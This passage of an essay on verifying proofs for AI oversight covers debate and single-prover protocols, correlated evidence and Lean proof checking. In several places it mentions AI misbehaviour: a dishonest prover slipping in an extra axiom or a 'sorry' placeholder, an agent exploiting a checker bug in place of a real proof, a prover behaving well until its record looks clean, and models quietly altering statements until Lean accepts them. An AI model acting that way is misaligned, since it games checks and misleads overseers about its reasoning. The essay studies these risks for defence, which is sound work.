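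x² − (4x − 3) = (x − 1)(x − 3),

which is zero only at x = 1 and x = 3. Changing one number in the list has changed 99 of the 101 entries in the encoding. The same thing happens with long lists. If two lists of 10,000 numbers differ anywhere, their encodings agree in at most 9,999 places, which is under 1% of an encoding with a million entries.

This shows that two lists differ, but a proof checker has no correct copy to compare against. The rule for a valid step must therefore also be written as arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "a and b" becomes a × b. An AND gate with inputs a and b and output c is correct when c − ab = 0. The faulty gate in the circuit debate had inputs 1 and 0 and output 1, so c − ab = 1 − (1 × 0) = 1 instead of 0.

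Suppose there are three such gates. The prover encodes the three values of a as one polynomial, and does the same for b and c. Let E(x) = c(x) − a(x)b(x). All three gates are correct exactly when E is zero at 1, 2 and 3, which means that E is a multiple of (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). The prover also writes down the other factor, H, and the checker tests at one random x whether

E(x) = H(x)(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3).

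If even one gate is wrong, no choice of H makes the two sides the same polynomial. Both sides have degree at most 4, so they agree in at most 4 of the 101 places, and one random test exposes the error at least 96% of the time. A full construction must also test that the prover's texts encode low-degree polynomials and that each gate's inputs are the outputs of the right earlier gates.

Passing these tests shows that a valid proof exists, but not that the prover's first draft was valid, because the prover may have repaired the draft before encoding it.

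### A judge without a formula

The checker in this example might pick x = 57, where a and b could be 17 and 60. The rule c − ab works for any numbers, so it doesn't matter that there is no gate number 57 or that 17 is neither true nor false.

There is no such formula for a mathematician's judgement. A checker can ask a mathematician whether line 6,214 follows from lines 212 and 5,870, but not whether a step is sound when one of its premises has the truth value 17. Without answers to questions of the second kind, the checker can compare the proof with the mathematician's judgement only at the real steps, where a single error is as hard to find as before.

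Complexity theorists say that a result *relativises* if it remains true when everyone can consult the same black box. The 2018 result that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE relativises, because its proof still works when the judge H can consult a black box. Without a black box, a single untrusted prover can do as much as two debaters by turning the question into polynomials, but that result doesn't relativise. A human judge has to be treated as a black box, which rules out the polynomial method, so in theory the critic makes up for its absence.

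Barbara and colleagues summarise two earlier results that make this precise. In 1994 Chang and others proved that if the black box is a random function, then with probability 1 there are problems in PSPACE that a single prover cannot settle. The same year, Fortnow constructed a black box with which, for any fixed power of the question's length, some problem in NP has no proof encoding that a polynomial-time checker can verify by reading that many bits.

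Barbara and colleagues prove that a checker facing one prover can't save many questions in general. A companion result shows that when the prover has to supply a solution to a problem of this kind, its message can't in general be much shorter than the solution. So a prover can't avoid the difficulty by compressing the proof.

Chen and colleagues quote AISI's alignment team as saying that a result about interactive proofs "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety. This is a sensible rule of thumb when the verdict depends on human judgement, but it doesn't apply to formal proofs, because the checker is a program whose code is known. It may also be too strict for human judgement, because a mathematician who accepts one use of induction will probably accept a similar one. But nobody has turned such regularities into anything as useful as a polynomial.

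### When one prover is enough

Chen and colleagues look for conditions under which a checker can rely on a single prover even though the computation consults a black box. Their first condition is that the computation is ε-robust, meaning that its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the black box's answers are wrong. Their fastest protocol for this case has four steps.

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and lists every question to the judge, with its answer.
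2. The prover sends a hash of the list, so that it can't change the list later.
3. The prover shows that the listed answers lead to the claimed result. This step needs no black box, because the list has taken its place, so methods related to the PCP theorem work again.
4. The checker picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the judge answers the same questions.

If ε is 1%, the judge answers 200 questions, whether the list has a hundred thousand entries or ten billion. When the result is false, more than 1% of the entries are wrong, so the chance that all 200 questions miss the errors is less than 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. With 459 questions, that chance is less than 1%.

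This version assumes that the prover can't break the hash. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that work against a prover with unlimited computing power, but when questions depend on earlier answers, the number of questions grows with the number of layers of dependence. Guan and colleagues return the prover to a saved state before each question, so they need only on the order of 1/ε questions and no cryptography. Their digit-classifier test was easy, however, because they selected 50 images on which the vote wasn't close. Typically, about 30% of the votes would have had to change to reverse the result. They also point out that the checker could have estimated a simple majority like this without a prover, by sampling about the same number of votes. The protocol becomes useful when later questions depend on earlier answers.

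If a proof has 10,000 necessary steps, even one wrong answer invalidates it, so ε has to be below 1/10,000. Then 2/ε is more than 20,000 questions, which is more than twice as many as it takes to check every step.

Goldwasser and Kalai use a weaker condition that suits proofs slightly better. Only false claims have to be robust, meaning that the prover must give many wrong answers to reach a false conclusion. A valid proof can therefore be fragile. But an invalid proof with only one false step still fails the condition, and the checker can't know in advance how many false steps an invalid proof has.

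Chen and colleagues suggest making a computation robust by rephrasing each question, or putting it to several people, and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless judges, but it doesn't spread the error from a false step to the answers about other steps. The misreported answers become a smaller fraction of the list, because the repetition also adds questions about all the true steps. With one question for each of the 10,000 steps, the prover has to misreport one answer in 10,000 to pass off a false step. With three questions per step, it has to misreport two of the 30,000 answers, or one in 15,000. With 99 questions per step, the fraction falls to one in 19,800.

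The PCP encoding avoids this by making every entry depend on every step. Nobody knows how to do the same for an argument in ordinary language. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of research problems, notes that error correction can make unreliable computations reliable in several theoretical settings, and asks whether similar theorems hold for natural language.

Chen and colleagues' other condition is that the judge's answers form a low-degree polynomial, O. The prover then finds a polynomial G whose value at i encodes the i-th question, and a polynomial F whose value at i is the answer. F(x) must equal O(G(x)) at every x, including those that don't correspond to any question. The checker picks one x at random, asks the judge the single question G(x), and compares the answer with F(x). With 10,000 questions and a judge's polynomial of degree 1,000, an incorrect F can agree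 with O(G(x)) at no more than ten million values of x. If x is chosen from 2¹²⁸ values, the error has almost no chance of going undetected.

This would be ideal for checking a proof, since one question would expose a single false step however many steps the proof had. But G(x) at a random x almost certainly isn't the code of any sentence, so a mathematician can't answer the question. Chen and colleagues point out that any database can be extended to such a polynomial, and so can a table of a mathematician's rulings. But the polynomial's value at a random point depends on the whole table, so someone would have to collect every ruling first.

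If someone has already collected the judge's answers, a different method helps later readers. Goldwasser and Kalai consider a black box that attaches a digital signature to each answer, which anyone can verify but only the black box can produce. The prover can then supply a short certificate that the signed answers lead to the claimed result. Readers don't have to question the judge, and the method works even if one wrong answer would change the result. For a proof, a referee would still have to rule on all 10,000 steps once. After that, anyone relying on the proof could check the certificate instead of repeating the work, though any mistake the referee made would carry over into the certificate.

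### More evidence for the theorem

Mathematicians add redundancy by looking for a second proof, working out special cases and testing formulas on a computer. Most of this gives evidence about whether the theorem is true rather than whether a particular proof of it is correct.

Evidence that a theorem is true is only weak evidence that a particular proof of it is valid. Suppose a theorem has a 50% chance of being true, and a model's proofs of true theorems are valid 20% of the time. The model's proof then has a 10% chance of being valid. If someone else proves the theorem beyond doubt, that chance rises to 20%. More evidence for the theorem can't raise it further, because the remaining doubt is about the model's reasoning. That doubt doesn't matter to someone who only wants to use the theorem, but it matters to a developer who wants to reward valid reasoning. If the developer rewarded every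 proof of a true theorem, four out of five rewards would go to invalid proofs.

A second proof is strong evidence for a theorem if its errors are independent of the first proof's. If the theorem is false, every proof of it must contain an error, so a critic has a chance to find one in each. AI critics in one test missed about 40% of the errors in research papers. At that rate, a critic checking three proofs with one error each would miss all three errors 6.4% of the time, if the misses are independent. But adding proofs doesn't make random spot checks more effective. Three invalid proofs of 10,000 steps each may contain only three false steps among 30,000, the same proportion as one false step in a single proof.

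Numerical tests can be very strong evidence about a single step if the step is an algebraic identity. Suppose a proof replaces (a + b)(a − b) with a² + b², when it should be a² − b². The two expressions differ by 2b², so any test with a nonzero b will reveal the mistake. The error shows up at almost every input without any added redundancy, for the same reason as in the PCP encoding. Most steps in a research proof aren't identities, and a numerical test may not make sense for them.

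Tests of a theorem's conclusion are less reliable. For every x from 2 upwards that anyone has tried, there are fewer primes up to x than an estimate called the logarithmic integral predicts. But J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the order reverses infinitely often. The first reversal is probably near 10³¹⁶, which is far too large to check by direct count. Billions of successful tests were weak evidence here because they shared the weakness of using only small numbers.

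*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) proposes a "heuristic estimator" that would take a statement and a set of informal arguments and always give a best guess at the probability that the statement is true. A proof checker, by contrast, gives no verdict on a statement until it receives a valid proof. One test case is the conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. A number near n is prime with probability about 1/ln n. If the primality of n and of n + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln n)², and adding this up over all n gives infinitely many pairs. The estimator should therefore give the conjecture a probability close to 1, and lower it only if someone undermines the assumption of independence.

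That assumption can fail completely. The same calculation gives a chance of 1/(ln n)³ that n, n + 2 and n + 4 are all prime, and these chances also add up to infinity. But one of the three numbers is always divisible by 3, so the only such triple of primes is 3, 5, 7. An estimator that hadn't received this argument would be wrongly confident that there are infinitely many such triples.

### When the evidence shares a flaw

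The 2025 version of prover-estimator debate used redundancy to make arguments stable. Each subclaim would have several independent pieces of evidence, and the majority would decide. The post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* examines what happens if the evidence isn't independent. It doesn't dispute the theorem, which explicitly assumes independence, and it credits the paper with raising the problem.

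The post's main example is a shared blind spot. Each piece of evidence is wrong with probability ε, but all the pieces rest on the same possibly faulty assumption, so they are either all right or all wrong. Checking one piece doesn't reveal this dependence, because each piece is wrong as often as independent evidence would be. The majority is therefore also wrong with probability ε, however much evidence the prover adds.

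The post wrongly calls this the worst possible case. The prover needs only a bare majority of the votes, so when a flaw affects more pieces than that, the extra errors don't help the prover. The table compares three patterns in which each piece of evidence is wrong 10% of the time. In the last column, the flaw affects a randomly chosen bare majority, such as 6 pieces out of 11.

| Pieces of evidence | Majority wrong if errors are independent | If all pieces fail together | If a bare majority fails together |
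|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 10% | 15% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 10% | 18.3% |
| 21 | 0.00014% | 10% | 19.1% |

So with many pieces, partly linked errors can defeat the majority almost twice as often as perfectly linked ones.

The mistake comes from the way the post uses Cantelli's inequality, a standard bound on how often a random quantity can lie far above its average. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two pieces of evidence, and let v = rε(1 − ε). For a very large number of pieces, the inequality limits the chance that the majority is wrong to

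v / (v + (½ − ε)²).

When ε = 10%, this limit is attainable only while r is below about 0.44, the point at which the limit reaches 20%. For the blind spot, r is 1 and the formula gives 36%, but the true figure is 10%. The post is therefore wrong to say that the limit is always attainable and that the blind spot attains it.

The post also understates the danger of small correlations. It calculates that with r = 0.01, any amount of evidence is equivalent to at most 100 independent votes. That is correct for the variance of the average vote, but it is a poor guide to how often the majority is wrong. If each vote is wrong 10% of the time, 100 independent votes would almost never produce a wrong majority, but votes with r = 0.01 can produce one up to 0.56% of the time. These corrections strengthen the post's central point that checking pieces of evidence one at a time can't reveal the danger.

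As a partial defence, the post suggests estimating the correlation from past debates with the same prover. But a flaw that occurs once in 180 debates will often not appear in the first hundred, and someone would need to know the right answers to those debates. The post also acknowledges that a prover could behave well until its record looked clean.

The objection applies to the majority-vote construction more than to the repaired theorem, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues' revised definition of stability already allows for linked errors. For a majority of 11 pieces, all in favour, ρ is 11/6, and 11/6 × 10% is 18.3%, the figure in the table. This figure measures how far errors about the evidence can distort the vote's verdict, not whether the vote is a good guide to the theorem. Even if a debate correctly established that a formula passed all of a billion tests, the formula could still fail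 at 10³¹⁶.

UK AISI lists the independence of evidence as a separate open problem. One suggestion is to let the debaters argue about whether the evidence is independent. UK AISI says this risks infinite regress, since evidence about independence may also share a flaw.

Mathematics has one advantage here, because a written proof shows much of what it depends on. Suppose three proofs of a theorem each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If they are independent, all three are wrong 0.1% of the time. If they all cite a lemma that has a 2% chance of being false, and are otherwise independent, all three are wrong about 2% of the time, or twenty times as often. A critic can find the shared lemma by comparing the citations, and the debaters can then concentrate on it. But if one model wrote all three proofs, they may also share an unstated misconception.

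## Leaving the steps to a proof checker

A formal proof can't rely on an unstated misconception, because a program checks every step and rejects any that depends on something not written down. Mathematicians write formal proofs with software called proof assistants. The most popular is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013.

### How Lean checks a step

A mathematician or an AI model usually writes a formal proof as a series of commands, such as "simplify this" or "use induction on n", which Lean expands into individual inferences. A small program called the kernel then checks each inference against fixed rules. If the kernel is sound, it will reject any bad proof caused by mistakes in the rest of the software. The kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, has only ten rules of inference and a few hundred lines of code, according to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*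 (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015).

The proof that 2 = 1 shows how Lean handles a false step. Line 5 divides both sides of (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b) by a − b. Lean allows division by zero and defines the result as 0, so the division makes both sides 0. But line 5 also cancels a − b to leave a + b = b, and the rule for cancelling requires a proof that a − b isn't zero. Line 1 sets a equal to b, so no such proof exists, and the kernel rejects line 5 without anyone having to suspect it first.

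The kernel checks every step, so it reliably catches even a single error among a million. This is consistent with the lower bound that Li and colleagues proved, because the kernel still examines all million steps. Each check takes so little computation that the number of steps hardly matters.

New proofs can also use results already in Lean's library, Mathlib. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors.

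### What still has to be trusted

The kernel may have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, which led to a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try this without being told to.

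The usual precaution is to export the finished proof and run it through several checkers written by different programmers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. But all of them implement Lean's logic, so they would share any flaw in that logic. Breitner therefore created con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false statement, assuming set theory.

Lean has three standard axioms, including a version of the axiom of choice. A dishonest prover could add a fourth that asserts the theorem, or leave the placeholder "sorry" where a proof should be, which produces only a warning. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and the placeholder appears on that list, so both tricks are easy to detect if somebody checks it.

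The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the theorem people had in mind, so that still has to be checked.

### The Kepler conjecture

Kepler claimed in 1611 that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid used to stack cannonballs, which fills about 74% of space. Samuel Ferguson and Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied heavily on computer calculations. Twelve referees reviewed it for years, until they "became exhausted and quit", as Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. The full proof appeared in 2006, although the referees had not completely certified it.

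The referees had, in effect, done a spot check. They examined many specific assertions in detail, found them essentially correct in every case, and came away strongly convinced. But this was weak evidence that the proof had no mistakes at all, and its most technically difficult part contained what Hales and colleagues describe as the most significant error they found.

In 2003 Hales had announced Flyspeck, a project to give a formal proof. It finished in 2014, after about 20 person-years of work, and produced around half a million lines of proof. One part, a set of inequalities, took some 5,000 processor-hours to verify. The team also corrected hundreds of small errors.

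Flyspeck established the theorem, but it didn't certify the proof that the referees had read. The team had rewritten the argument to make it easier to formalise, and they say they can't vouch for the original. They also split the work between two proof assistants and translated one statement between them by hand. They considered that translation the step most vulnerable to error, though it required no mathematical reasoning.

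### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the primes. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) notes that the release consisted of a four-page note and the Lean code, without a paper. Reading all 17 million lines at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days.

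The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct, and gave four reasons.

1. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, and all got the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
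4. Several checkers in different programming languages had accepted the exported proof. The export contains only data, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere with the check.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, gives the results of many of these checks. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independent checker called nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes, and con-leche checked 1,468,418 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. At one minute per declaration, a person would need about 12 working years.

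Some checkers couldn't check the whole proof at first. The versions of con-leche and one other checker that came with Lean couldn't handle one kind of definition in the proof, so they gave no verdict. A third checker reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 files, and accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. None of the checkers rejected the proof.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. Rubinstein (2026) reports checks of both versions on computers at the University of Waterloo in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Six kernels accepted the shorter version after a five-hour run.

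In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes another result from that week, AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both proofs also have Lean versions. VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, had been open since the late 1970s.

None of these cases required a critic to find the false step or a judge to rule on one. The checks would have been just as reliable if the prover had been dishonest or had reached its proof by a route that nobody can follow.

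### Disputes about the statement

To trust the short version, a person has to read about twenty lines and let a computer check the rest. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through those lines clause by clause. Mathlib defines the Riemann hypothesis as the claim that any complex number s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part ½, unless s is 1 or a negative even number.

The condition that s is not 1 came out of a dispute, which David Loeffler and Michael Stoll recount in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one. Loeffler's first formal statement didn't exclude s = 1. Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if the assigned value happened to be 0, then 1 would be a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal statement would be false for a reason that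 has nothing to do with primes. The value is about −0.977, and Mathlib contains a proof that it isn't 0. The extra condition is therefore unnecessary, but with it readers don't have to worry about the value at 1.

Debate handles this kind of disagreement well. The objection fits in a sentence and concerns one number, and a machine-checked proof settled the dispute.

A misstatement can also make a theorem far too easy. Suppose the task is to prove that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime, and the prover writes this in Lean:

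```
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n → p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime
```

In words, for every n there is a p such that *if* p is greater than n, then p and p + 2 are both prime. The statement compiles and looks about right. The critic objects, "Take p = 0." Zero is never greater than n, so the "if" part is false and the condition holds without any primes. The prover can prove it in one line, and the kernel will accept the proof. The intended statement has "and" (∧) in place of the arrow.

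A judge can follow this objection without knowing number theory. The critic can supply the one-line proof and have the kernel check it. The judge then only has to decide whether a theorem about primes should follow from a fact about zero.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to judging such claims, gives an example of the opposite mistake. The example states Fermat's Last Theorem as aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. A critic can again state the objection in one line, but this mistake is less dangerous because nobody can prove a false statement. A finished proof rules out false misstatements but not ones that are too weak, so a critic should look hardest for weakness, especially if training rewards the prover for every proof that the kernel accepts.

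Some statements need far more than twenty lines. At the time of the Xena post, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. The meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. The fact that Axiom's system had proved the statement was by far the best evidence that it was right, but a proof does little to rule out a statement that is too weak.

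The three-move protocol would suit this case. The critic would read all 5,600 lines and name one faulty definition, and the judge would compare it with a textbook. The judge would have far less to read than the proof, but the protocol wouldn't help where experts disagree about the right definition, as they do in the abc dispute.

### Translating proofs into Lean

Flyspeck took about 20 years of labour, but AI has made such translation much faster. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had produced in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to check their own papers. Compiling the largest projects still takes powerful hardware. The Xena post describes running out of memory on the Fermat proof and borrowing a machine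 with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often the translated statement matches the original. They asked for translations of 227 statements from university textbooks, but not for proofs. A translation passed if it compiled and model judges rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10.

| System | Compiled | Accepted as faithful |
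|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with search, a drafting tool and Lean's error messages | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

The first two systems had to satisfy two judges and the newer models only one, but this made little difference. In the second row, 67 translations compiled but were rejected, and human reviewers confirmed that 54 of them were wrong.

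When GPT-5.2 had no other tools, error messages raised the number of its translations that compiled from 54 to 203 and the number that were faithful from 45 to 127. They also raised the number that compiled but failed the faithfulness test from 9 to 76. A model that keeps revising a statement until Lean accepts it may change what the statement means.

One of the wrong translations was of a textbook claim that any nonempty set of real matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the formal conditions but doesn't contain the identity. Three reviewers scored this translation 10, 5 and 2. If a critic had pointed out the zero matrix, all three could have checked the same short calculation.

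For the newest models, the judge was a bigger problem than the translations. A review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol classified only 4 of the judge's 54 rejections as real translation errors, although Opus was partly reviewing its own work. Zhang and colleagues explain that this is to be expected when few translations are unfaithful. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of translations are unfaithful, 79% of its rejections will be correct, but if 1% are unfaithful, only 8% will be correct. As translators improve, a bare verdict of "unfaithful" is less likely to be correct, so it becomes more important for the critic to say exactly what is wrong.

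Published Lean code may also prove less than a reader assumes. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, 290 theorems came with code, and in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said the code covered the main results.

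Translating the *proof* faithfully is harder still. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, planted small errors in correct proofs and checked whether the errors remained after translation. For example, if a proof went from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, they would change the 14 to 16 and see which number appeared in the Lean version.

The Lean code usually matched the original proof rather than the altered one. When Gui and colleagues planted a wrong number or symbol, five of the seven models kept the error in only 6.3% of the outputs that could be classified. The two systems built for translating proofs kept it more often, in 41.8% and 26.1%. When the reasoning behind a step was deleted, the models often supplied their own. Most of the seven were small, and the strongest was Gemini 3.1 Pro, so current models may behave differently. The study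 also asked for Lean code that compiles, which encourages models to repair errors.

Silent repairs make the translation useless as a test of the written proof, because a flawed proof can produce a valid Lean version. They do help readers who only want to know whether the theorem is true. A developer who wants to reward valid reasoning would do better to have the prover write in Lean from the start, so that the kernel checks the proof it submits.

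### What a checker leaves out

Many of the arguments debate was meant for have no formal version. No proof checker can decide whether a study of caffeine had a serious flaw, or whether people would object to a plan's consequences. Someone could write such an argument in Lean with each judgement as an assumption, and the checker would confirm that the conclusion follows from them. A debate would then only have to cover the assumptions. But if the conclusion needs all of them, one false assumption still overturns it, and finding that assumption is as hard as before.

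A formal proof may also leave its readers without an understanding of the argument. Peter Scholze, one of the two mathematicians who disputed Mochizuki's proof, had doubts about a difficult proof of his own and asked for a formal check. Slides on the Lean (2026) website describe how a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Lean did help people follow the argument, and Scholze called it an assistant "in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is".

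In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but they are deeply concerned by calls to do it as quickly as possible. They think a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage.

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not yet have a complete written explanation. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft, written with the help of several AI models, that aims to present the argument in the style of classical number theory. The draft derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright. For those claims, a reader still has to rely on the Lean code.
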